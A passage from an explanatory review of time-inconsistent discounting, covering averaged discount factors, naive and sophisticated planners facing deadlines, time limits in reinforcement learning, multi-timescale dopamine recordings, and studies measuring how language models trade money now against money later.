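| 10 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Early in a long task, the agent plans to keep investing until five steps remain, as the 0.9 agent would. It actually stops after investing with ten steps remaining, and skips the last five investments it had planned. It drops the first three of these, with nine, eight and seven steps remaining, only when they are due, and the other two shortly before they are due.

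The example separates three causes of stopping. The horizon alone would make an agent stop when fewer than four steps remain. The planned discounting raises this threshold to five steps. Restarting the weights raises it again to ten, and only this last increase is a change of plan.

### Keeping the starting weights

A committed agent grows more patient over time, and this can outweigh the effect of the shrinking horizon for a while, as in a task that starts with nine steps remaining. The table again shows the value of the payments per unit of cost.

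| Step | Steps remaining | Starting weights kept | Weights restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The committed agent refuses the first investment and then makes the next four, although each yields fewer payments than the one before. It stops only when four steps remain. A naive agent makes the same plan at step 0 but never invests.

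### When the state sets the discount factor

With a state-dependent discount factor, an agent can favour near-term payoffs either more or less as a deadline approaches. For example, suppose the delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.5 when its battery is low and 0.9 when it is full. If the battery is low with eight steps remaining but will be full from the next step on, the payments from investing now are worth 0.85, so the robot refuses. One step later they are worth 1.41, so it invests. The robot has become more willing to wait for payoffs even though the deadline is closer.

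If the battery instead runs low when six steps remain, the robot makes its last investment with ten steps remaining, as does the averaged agent that restarts its weights. The robot planned to stop there because it accounted for the later drop in its discount factor. An observer could tell the two agents apart by checking, well in advance, when each expects to stop investing. The robot would expect to stop with ten steps remaining, and the naive averaged agent with five.

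### When the payoff date is uncertain

An agent with one constant discount factor can also switch to a sooner reward as its date approaches. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) illustrates this with a blackbird choosing whether to wait by a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, which makes both more appealing. As time passes without ripe fruit, the chance of an early harvest shrinks, and this matters more for the blackberries because they are the larger reward.

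For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is choosing between a reward of 1 due at step 5 and a reward of 1.4 due at step 10. At the start, each reward has a 5 percent chance of arriving at each earlier step, and the larger reward is worth more (0.654 against 0.627). If neither has arrived after two steps, the smaller reward is worth more (0.743 against 0.733). The agent switches because it has learned that neither reward arrived in those two steps, and it could have included the switch in its original plan.

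The result depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. If only the sooner reward could arrive early, waiting without receiving it would lower its value and leave the later reward's chances unchanged, so the agent need not switch to the sooner one. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges suited to typical uncertainty about timing. These urges can lead to inconsistent choices when the dates are fixed.

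They also argue that Sozou's model, in which the hazard rate is constant but unknown, predicts the opposite of the familiar reversal. In their example, a person can spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 or eight hours on April 15, and in February prefers the shorter job. If the task might disappear but hasn't by the end of March, the person should conclude that it is unlikely to disappear in the next two weeks either, and be even more determined to do it on April 1. This is correct if the person's discount weights are beliefs, but if they are tastes that restart at every step, the person still puts the job off.

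### A task with a due date

Suppose an agent has to do a job once, no later than step 4. The penalty for doing it is 1 at step 0 and grows by 35 percent per step, to 1.35, 1.82, 2.46 and 3.32.

The cost of the job grows by a factor of 1.35 with each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step multiplies the discounted cost by 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215, so the agent does the job immediately. With a discount factor of 0.7, each step multiplies it by 0.945, so the agent plans from the start to wait until the deadline, and does so. Waiting reduces the cost, discounted to the start, from 1 to about 0.80.

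The averaged agent is also drawn to delay, but wants only a short one.

| Delay before doing the job | Cost, judged now |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 step | 0.945 |
| 2 steps | 0.966 |
| 3 steps | 1.051 |
| 4 steps | 1.193 |

The naive agent plans to do the job at step 1. By then all the costs have grown by 35 percent, so the comparison between acting now and acting one step later is the same as before. The agent puts the job off again at every step until the deadline forces it to act. Judged from the start, doing the job at the deadline costs 1.19, which is more than doing it at once.

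The sophisticated agent works backwards from the deadline, so the loss from waiting in the table below depends on when its later selves will actually do the job.

| Step | Cost of acting now | When the job is done if the agent waits | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.32 | – | – | Act |
| 3 | 2.46 | Step 4 | 2.33 | Wait |
| 2 | 1.82 | Step 4 | 1.76 | Wait |
| 1 | 1.35 | Step 4 | 1.42 | Act |
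| 0 | 1 | Step 1 | 0.945 | Wait |

At step 1, the agent knows that if it waits, its later selves will leave the job until step 4. That delay is too long, so it does the job immediately. The agent can therefore safely wait at step 0, and the outcome, with a cost of 0.945, is the best available by its standards at that step.

### Costs now or rewards now

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) analyses a similar problem using quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. A cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays. In one version, a person has to miss one film to write a report. In the other, the person has a coupon for one film.

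| Problem | Time-consistent person | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which film to miss for the report | First (worth 3) | Fourth (13) | Second (5) |
| Which film to see | Fourth (13) | Third (8) | First (3) |

The naive person puts off the report because its cost is immediate, and foresight limits that delay. But foresight makes the result worse when the reward is immediate. The sophisticated person knows they would settle for the film worth 8 on the third Saturday, so they would take the 5 on the second instead of waiting for the 8. Knowing this too, they take the 3 on the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one in either kind of problem.

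The same happens in the running example if the growing cost becomes a growing reward. Suppose an agent can collect a reward once, by step 10, and the reward starts at 1 and grows by 35 percent per step. At the start, the best plan is to wait until step 10, which is worth 3.52. The naive agent follows this plan until step 8, two steps before the deadline, when the final reward is worth only 0.966 times the immediate one. It then takes the immediate reward, which is worth 2.40 judged from the start. The sophisticated agent expects every later self to take the reward as soon as it can, so it takes the reward of 1 at step 0.

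Whether an agent takes a near-term payoff just before the deadline therefore depends on what it foresees as well as on how it discounts. In this example, the naive agent switches near the end, while the sophisticated agent gives up at the beginning and doesn't change its behaviour later.

### How costly can delay become?

The naive agent's loss increases rapidly as the deadline for the job with the growing cost moves later. The table gives the cost judged from step 0.

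| Deadline | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Step 2 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Step 4 | 1.19 | 0.945 |
| Step 10 | 3.52 | 0.945 |
| Step 20 | 24.6 | 0.966 |

The sophisticated agent never incurs a cost above 1, because it could always have acted at the start. This matches O'Donoghue and Rabin's finding that, when costs are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people. The reverse holds when rewards are immediate, where only sophisticated people can be severely harmed.

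*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) studies how large such losses can be in any task. It represents a task as a graph, with points for stages of progress and links for actions, each with a cost. The naive agent counts the cost of its next action in full and multiplies all later costs by β. The paper starts from a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept meaning to send a package the next day and left it unsent for months. If the cost of sending it grows each day by a constant factor smaller than 1/β, the agent always waits, and the final cost grows exponentially with the number of days.

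In the running example, the naive agent always waits if the growth factor is below 1/0.7 (about 1.43). If the factor is also above 1/0.9 (about 1.11), the loss judged from the start grows exponentially. In this same range, the agent changes its choice between a reward of 1 and a larger one a step later.

Kleinberg and Oren prove that losses of this size require a task structured like Akerlof's. If the agent's cost is exponentially larger than the minimum, the graph must contain a long chain of stages, each with its own way to the goal, which gives the agent many successive opportunities to postpone.

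Variation in the agent's impatience can also limit the harm from procrastination. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) draws the strength of the bias independently at each step and derives conditions under which the worst-case cost stays within a constant multiple of the optimal cost. Suppose an agent multiplies all future costs by either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability at each step. It does the growing job as soon as it draws 0.9, so its average undiscounted cost is below 1.54 however late the deadline is. The naive averaged agent's cost is 20.1 with a deadline at step 10. The draws must be independent because an agent stuck with the factor 0.5 for many steps would keep waiting.

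### Can an earlier deadline help?

An earlier deadline is better for the naive agent in the last table because it limits how often the agent can postpone the job. An intermediate deadline can help in the same way. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who has three weeks to complete two projects for a reward of 16. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both.

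In the first week, the student's best plan is to do one project in each of the last two weeks. In the second week, doing one project now and one later costs 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both until the third week costs 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the third week, the two projects cost 9 and the reward is worth only 8 to her, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she does it, because 6 is less than 8, and then finishes the other. The reward and costs are unchanged, and she succeeds because she can no longer leave both projects until the third week.

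Extra opportunities can harm an agent that never uses them. The economist David Freeman shows that an additional chance to do a task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier. In the running example, if the agent can do the growing job only at steps 0, 2 and 5, the naive and sophisticated agents both do it at step 2. If step 3 is also available, the naive agent postpones the job at step 2 and again at step 3, and finishes at step 5. The sophisticated agent still acts at step 2.

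With opportunities at steps 0, 2 and 6, both agents again act at step 2. Adding an opportunity at step 3 now makes the sophisticated agent act at step 0, because it foresees that at step 2 it would wait for step 3, which is later than it can accept at step 0.

A sophisticated agent may want to set its own deadline. With a final deadline at step 6, it does the growing job at step 0, at a cost of 1, because it expects that it would otherwise delay until step 3. It would give up as much as 0.055 for a binding deadline at step 1. With a final deadline at step 4, it already gets its best outcome and would give up nothing for an earlier one. An agent that declines to set a deadline is therefore not necessarily naive.

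In two field studies and one laboratory study, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, found that people set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, but that these deadlines improved performance less than some deadlines set by others. They concluded that people know they tend to procrastinate and only partly correct for it.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the second study and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. In the original, evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters had produced the best performance. The published version of the replication describes the participants as adults at a large public university in the United States. The result weakens the main experimental evidence that well-placed deadlines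 improve people's work, so the student in the graph model illustrates only a possible mechanism. It leaves open whether people want deadlines, and it does not affect the calculations above.

### Learners that cannot see the clock

The agents discussed so far had access to the time remaining, but designers train many learning agents in fixed-length episodes without this information. Pardo and colleagues show why this distorts the agents' value estimates. In temporal-difference learning, the target for a state's value is r + γV(s′) before the time limit and only r at the limit. An agent that cannot distinguish these cases learns a single value for the state, somewhere between the two targets.

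If a learner receives a reward of 1 at every step of a ten-step episode but cannot observe the time step, its value estimate V converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.9γV, because one step in ten is the last.

| Steps left, including this one | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.51 | 4.26 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned without a clock | 1.82 | 5.26 | 3.54 |

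At the last step, the output for a discount factor of 0.5 is too high by 0.82, and the output for 0.9 is too high by 4.26. The error is larger for the 0.9 output because it gives more weight to rewards that will never arrive. An agent that combines several discount factors can therefore overestimate future rewards near a time limit, which may hide any shift toward near-term payoffs.

Pardo and colleagues found such errors in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and each episode lasted at most three steps. The learner without a clock gave a square next to the larger reward its correct value of 49. Their formula implies that it gives a square four moves away a value of about 12, although no agent could reach the reward in time. This learner always moved toward the nearest reward, while a learner given the remaining time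 stayed where it was if it could not reach a reward before the episode ended.

A learner without a clock also cannot change its behaviour as the deadline approaches, unless something else in its situation indicates the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the investment that costs 1 and pays 0.3 per step gains about 0.51 in a 20-step episode, averaged over the steps at which it could be made. The learner should therefore invest at every step, including the last. In a ten-step episode, the investment loses about 0.06 on average, so the learner should never invest, even at the start.

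The remedy depends on whether the deadline is real. If the task ends at the limit, the designer can add the remaining time to the agent's input, or the elapsed time if the limit never changes. In a simulation of a hopping robot, an agent given this input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". If the limit exists only to make training convenient, this leap is a mistake because the robot would fall and be unable to continue. The algorithm should then use r + γV(s′) at the limit too. A robot trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

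### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here directly tests whether a learner with several discount factors changes its plans as a deadline approaches. The closest is an experiment by Moghimi and colleagues in which a simulated investor can buy an early goal or save for one at a fixed end date. But the investor keeps its starting weights, so the experiment could not reveal an unplanned shift. Their comparison of fixed and changing weights on Atari games also provides little evidence about deadlines because, as Pardo and colleagues note, agents in those games hardly ever reach the time limit.

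The repeated investment would be a suitable test. In a 30-step task, an agent that sees the time left and resets to equal weights on the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 should make its last investment with ten steps remaining. An agent that starts with the same weights but lets them change over time should continue investing until five steps remain. The experimenter would also have to record each agent's plan at the start, because an agent with state-dependent discounting could stop with ten steps remaining without having revised its plan.

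## What has been measured in animals and language models?

Dopamine neurons in mice and rats appear to use many discount factors at once, but the recordings do not show that the animals' choices follow an average of those factors. Some language models' choices between money now and more money later fit a hyperbolic discount curve, though their answers change with the wording of the question. None of the language-model studies discussed here tests time consistency, which would require asking a model about the same two dated rewards at two different times.

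### Discount factors in single neurons

Dopamine neurons fire more when events turn out better than the animal expected, so their activity resembles the temporal-difference error. A cue that predicts a reward makes them fire more, but less so if the reward is far away. Experimenters can therefore estimate how steeply each neuron discounts by varying the delay.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, used this method with eight mice. On each trial a mouse smelled one of four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Masset and colleagues recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their selection criteria. Some of these neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The fitted discount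 factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbola did.

If the brain weighted all these neurons' curves equally, the average would be present-biased. By the variance formula for averaged discounting, its one-step factor would rise from 0.56 for the first second of delay to about 0.64 for the next. The true rise would probably be smaller, because some of the spread between neurons is measurement error.

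In the second task, a mouse watched a virtual corridor move past at a fixed speed, and water arrived 7.35 seconds after the start regardless of what the mouse did. The value of the mouse's position rises as the reward gets closer. Suppose it rises from 4 to 5 between two moments. The temporal-difference error is then 5γ − 4, which is 0.5 for a neuron with a discount factor γ of 0.9, zero for one with 0.8, and −1.5 for one with 0.5. If the value keeps growing by the same proportion, the first neuron becomes steadily more active and the last one steadily less active. Of 90 neurons from 13 mice, 53 became significantly more active and 32 significantly less. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

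Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day. A neuron's discount factor in one task had a rank correlation of 0.45 with its discount factor in the other. The differences between neurons are therefore partly lasting properties of the cells, but a neuron's factor in one task only roughly predicts its factor in the other.

### Telling a small reward soon from a large one later

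Having several discount factors is useful even if the brain never averages them. With a factor of 0.5, a reward of 1 in one step and a reward of 2 in two steps are both worth 0.5, so this value alone can't distinguish them. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.62. Dividing a reward's value under the factor 0.5 by its value under 0.9 gives 5/9 if the reward is one step away and (5/9)² if it is two steps away, whatever its size. The ratio therefore identifies the delay, and the reward's size can then be calculated from either value.

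Masset and colleagues used a more general version of this calculation to estimate when the water would arrive, based on the neurons' responses to an odour. The estimates were close to the true delays. For the three longer delays, they were more accurate than estimates that assumed a single discount factor for all neurons.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) found in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how steeply they discount and in how they respond to rewards of different sizes. Together, the neurons' responses jointly encode reward size and timing, and the researchers used them to estimate how likely a reward of each size was at each delay.

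### Different time horizons in different parts of the brain

In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum, a brain region important for choosing actions by their value. The reward time horizon was shortest in the dorsolateral part, which is involved in the details of movement. It was longer in the dorsomedial part and longest in the ventral part, which helps organise behaviour over longer periods.

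Researchers measured the time horizon in a task where rats poked their noses into a port for sugar pellets, with a chance of reward that shifted between 10 and 90 percent. After a run of rewards, another one was less surprising and released less dopamine. This effect depended mainly on the most recent rewards when measured in the dorsolateral striatum, but on rewards over a much longer period in the ventral striatum.

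In another task, tones signalled a 75, 25 or 0 percent chance of a pellet a few seconds later. The tones produced only weak dopamine responses in the dorsolateral striatum, as expected if a delay of a few seconds removes most of a reward's value there. Mohebi and colleagues reproduced the main differences between the regions with a simulated network that learned three sets of values, with horizons of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. These correspond to discount factors of about 0.61, 0.90 and 0.999 per second. The researchers chose these horizons for the simulation rather than measuring them in the rats.

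The simulation also suggests why the ventral striatum was slower to distinguish the tones. A horizon of many minutes covers many trials, so every tone is followed by several rewards within that horizon, including the tone that signals no pellet. Values with a shorter horizon differ more between tones, and the network learns the difference faster.

An animal might use different horizons for different decisions instead of averaging them, with a short horizon to control its movements and a long one to decide where to look for food. Its choices would then depend on which part of the brain was in control, much like those of an agent whose state selects the discount factor.

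### From neurons to choices

In both of Masset and colleagues' tasks, the mice got water whatever they did, so there were no choices to compare with the neural recordings. The researchers used the mice's anticipatory licking as a rough measure of the animals' discounting, but this measure did not correlate with the discount factors of their neurons.

It is also unclear whether each neuron helps to learn its own set of values or they all help to learn one shared set. Masset and colleagues could explain the activity in the virtual corridor under either assumption. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulations, choices were hyperbolic with separate tables of values and exponential with a shared table, so the recordings are compatible with both kinds of behaviour.

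A stronger test would measure an animal's choices over several delays and check whether a weighted average of its neurons' discount curves predicts them. Experimenters could then silence the neurons that discount most steeply. In the running example, silencing the 0.5 component would make the agent wait one step for 1.3 instead of taking an immediate 1, and would remove its preference reversals. If the animal's discount curve is bent for some other reason, silencing these neurons might not have either effect.

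### Sequences of rewards

Even without recordings, well-chosen questions can separate rival explanations of hyperbolic choice. One explanation, proposed by William Alexander and Joshua Brown, is a single learner that discounts high values more steeply than low ones. Suppose the only reward is 12 and the discounting parameter k is 1. At each step back from the reward, the learner divides the next state's value V by 1 + V/12. The resulting values are 12, 6, 4 and 3, the same as those of the hyperbola 12/(1+t). Questions about one reward at a time therefore cannot distinguish this learner from an agent that averages exponential curves.

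The two models make different predictions about sequences of rewards. Under averaged discounting, a sequence is worth the sum of its rewards' separate values. In the single learner, rewards that are close together raise each other's value.

Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, tested this using hypothetical money with 25 people, nearly all of them students. The participants chose between a sum now and a delayed option, which was either one payment or three payments of 1,000 dollars spaced 12 or 60 months apart. The first payment was between 3 and 84 months away. For each delayed option, a program adjusted the immediate sum over 14 choices to narrow down the amount the person considered equally good.

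A hyperbola applied to each reward separately fitted the answers significantly better than the single learner did, with an average score of 324.6 compared with 327.0 (lower is better). The gap is small and the answers were noisy, but Zarr and colleagues found that their method could identify the correct model in equally noisy simulated data.

The evidence for a hyperbola was weaker. A simple exponential scored 325.9, which was not significantly worse than the hyperbola. It was also the best of the seven models for 7 of the 25 people, more than any other model. The experiment also cannot show that people have several discount factors, because someone who applied a single hyperbola to each reward and added up the results would give the same answers as someone who averaged many exponentials.

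### Curves from language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models chose between 1,000 dollars now and various sums after 1 to 60 months. The amounts at which a model switched to the later payment at each delay gave its discount curve. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbola closely. As models became larger, the hyperbola fitted their answers better and the exponential fitted them worse. The main comparison left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

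Simple interest also produces a hyperbolic discount curve, so a hyperbola does not necessarily mean that a model has a human-like bias. If a model adds 10 dollars per month of delay to an immediate payment of 1,000 dollars, its answers are 1,120 dollars after one year and 1,600 after five, and its discount curve is exactly 1/(1+0.01t), with t in months. Compounding at 1 percent a month instead gives 1,127 and 1,817 dollars and an exponential curve.

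If a model answers some versions of a question patiently and others impatiently, pooling the answers can also make its discount rate seem to fall with delay, as averaging exponential curves with different rates does. Longer delays also come with larger sums, so a model that discounts large sums less steeply, as people often do, will appear more patient at long delays.

*EconEvals* (2025) summarizes each model's choices between money now and money later as the annual interest rate that best fits them, with a reliability score for how good the fit is. This makes it easy to compare how patient models are, but a single rate cannot show whether a model's discount rate changes with the length of the delay.

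### How far the answers move

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard 27-item questionnaire that asks people to choose between a sum today and a larger sum later. The answers are used to estimate k, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount curve, per day of delay.

| Respondent | k | Value today of 100 dollars in 30 days |
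|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 93 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 72 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 57 |

The models look very patient on the questionnaire. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later sum in each question to find where the two Qwen models switched between the sooner and later payments. For Qwen3-4B, this gave a median k of 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire's estimate. At that rate, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 65 dollars today.

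Asking the models to write out their reasoning changed the results again. On 17 of the 27 questions, Qwen3-4B then never switched to the later payment, even when it was 20 times the immediate one, such as 620 dollars in a week instead of 31 dollars today. Qwen3-8B, playing a person addicted to heroin, mostly chose to wait and described this as part of its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars that it could have had immediately. Sometimes the final answer contradicted the written reasoning.

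Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the refusal to wait as present bias. But every question offered money today, so the answers show steep discounting and do not show whether the model would be more patient if both payments were far in the future.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much instructions could change the way 12 models chose between earlier and later payments. Each model saw a list of eight choices and named the first one at which it would take the later payment. From this the researchers calculated a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. They told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini shifted across nearly the full range. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

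DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. No model's answers changed with the country it was supposed to live in. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o's answers were scattered, although they had formed a smooth hyperbola in *Utility Engineering*. Mazyaki and colleagues used much smaller sums, about 20 cents, and a different question format, so a curve fitted to one set of questions may not predict answers to another.

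### Changing a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called *activations*. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) recorded Qwen3-32B's activations for pairs of short-term and long-term answers, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and where it wants to be in 10 years. They subtracted the average for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones. Adding this difference to the activations should push the model towards long-term answers, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

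They then asked the model to choose between a sum of money now and an equal or larger sum after one of 12 delays, from an hour to ten years. The table shows the effect of the strongest changes to one layer, averaged over all delays.

| Change to the activations | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate one | Share of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Towards short-term answers | 8.34 | 36% |
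| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards long-term answers | 1.12 | 80% |

For a ten-year delay, the multiple was more than 56 times as high with the short-term change as with the long-term one. Changes of the same size in random directions had smaller effects that were not consistently linked to patience. The questions used to find the direction were not about choosing between sums of money.

The direction may represent more than time, however. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. The strongest changes to the activations were more than a third of the activations' usual size. In a travel-planning test, a moderate push towards the long term improved a measure of how sensible the plans were, but a very strong push made it worse.

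Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The right change to one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and a slightly stronger change reduced the quality of the model's text. Both experiments show that researchers can make a model's answers more or less patient, but not whether the intervention changes how often the model would drop a plan.

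### What a valid test needs

These answers do not show which discount factor a developer used in training. That factor applies to rewards that arrive during training, whereas the money in a question is only part of the text. The model writes a few words and does not have to wait, whether it chooses 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow. A model trained with almost any discount factor could learn to give the answers that people give.

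Questions about money can still test the preferences a model expresses, if they cover the right comparisons. As in the earlier example of 100 or 110 dollars, a test for present bias compares the model's choice between two near payments with its choice between two distant ones, when it makes both choices on the same day. A test for inconsistency repeats the distant choice on day 30, when the first of those two payments is due.

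A language model's memory complicates the second comparison. If the conversation on day 30 doesn't include anything from day 0, the model can only discount from the new date, so a present-biased model will reverse its choice. If the conversation includes its earlier plan, the model may stick to that plan simply because it can read it. A good test would test the model both with and without the earlier conversation.

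Researchers should also repeat each question with the options in the opposite order. In one set of questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave the same answer after the swap in at most 6 percent of cases. If a model like this were asked twice about the same payments, its choice would seem to change at random, whereas present bias predicts switches only towards the sooner payment.

Factors other than discounting can also cause a switch. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that a change in how much the rewards are worth to the person at different dates can explain an apparent preference reversal. For example, a model may have a good reason to choose money on day 30 if it predicts that rent will be due that day.

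In most of the studies above, the sooner payment is always immediate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also includes pairs in which both payments are delayed. Such questions could reveal present bias, but the published charts plot how often the later payment was chosen against the delay and the size of the premium, without separating pairs that start soon from those that start later. Mazyaki and colleagues also used some pairs in which the sooner payment was a week away, but they summarised the answers as a single discount factor for each instruction. Neither study repeated a choice between the same dated payments at a later time.

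### A marshmallow test for language models

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) comes closest to testing a repeated choice. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two, using 19,200 simulated agents, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At every simulated minute, an agent could eat for a reward of 1 or keep waiting. Those that waited 20 minutes received a reward of 2.

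About 12.5 percent of the agents ate at the first opportunity, 11.6 percent gave in later, and 75.9 percent waited to the end. Discounting could explain the first group's choice. The agent in the running example would eat immediately too, since a reward of 2 twenty steps away is worth only about 0.12 to it.

Discounting alone cannot explain the agents that waited at first and then gave in. As the minutes pass, the larger reward gets closer and gains value, while the immediate one is still worth 1. So if an agent is sure the larger reward will come and its fixed discount curve falls with delay, it should either eat at once or wait to the end, even if it restarts the curve from the present every minute.

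Other features of the experiment probably had more influence. Agents that could not see what others were doing had 22 percent lower odds of eating in any given minute. Agents that had to question themselves before deciding had 42 percent higher odds of eating than agents for which this was optional. Agents playing a child had about 66 times the odds of those playing an adult. When Manakina and colleagues removed the assigned ages and cravings, nearly all the agents waited. The results are therefore better evidence of how the model plays a role than of its own patience.

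With a small change, this could test for preference reversals. The smaller reward could be available only at minute 10 and the larger one only at minute 12, and the agent could state its preference at the start and again at minute 10.

### When time or money runs out

A stated deadline should affect a model's choice even if the model does not discount at all. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by asking 30 models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. Some questions set a deadline for the result to count. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time.

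Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the six-month option in these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did so about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. Some of the perfect scores may reflect a simple rule, such as choosing the earlier payment for any date less than ten years away. The test shows whether a model can recognise a payment that would come too late, but it does not track the model's choices as a deadline approaches.

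Experiments with a running clock suggest that models often fail to keep track of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models had to agree a deal before time ran out. They closed the fewest deals when they were told the time limit only at the start, more when they saw a countdown at every turn, and the most when each turn included a reminder to act with urgency but no numbers. The models could evidently hurry when prompted. *AgentTime* (2026) reviews related tests and notes that agents still misjudge when their information is out of date, even if they have timestamps.

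The evidence on whether agents adapt to limited budgets is mixed. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes agents that search the web with a fixed number of tool calls. When they could see how many calls remained, they chose different strategies for large and small budgets and got better results. But in *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 hardly responded to its budget. Some questions required a research tool that used many budget units, and the full process took about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the tool in none of the cases with a budget of 202 units, in 0.9 percent with 370 and in 2.6 percent with 644. On easier questions that did not need the tool, Gemini used it in 19.4 percent of cases when its budget was large.

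Agents may also misjudge how much of their budget a task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to estimate, at each step of a task, how much more they would need. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at these estimates (correlation of about 0.35).

None of these experiments fits a discount function or compares an agent's later choices with its initial plan. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes earlier research on deadlines as concerned with reasoning quality, response length or time limits.

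If an agent turned to quick payoffs near a deadline, it might be discounting more steeply, or it might have stopped looking ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate these causes. Its statistical method uses a language model's actions to estimate how steeply the model discounts and how often it considers only the next step, while allowing for habit and random error. Applied to a task with a fixed end, the method could show which of these factors changes as time runs out.
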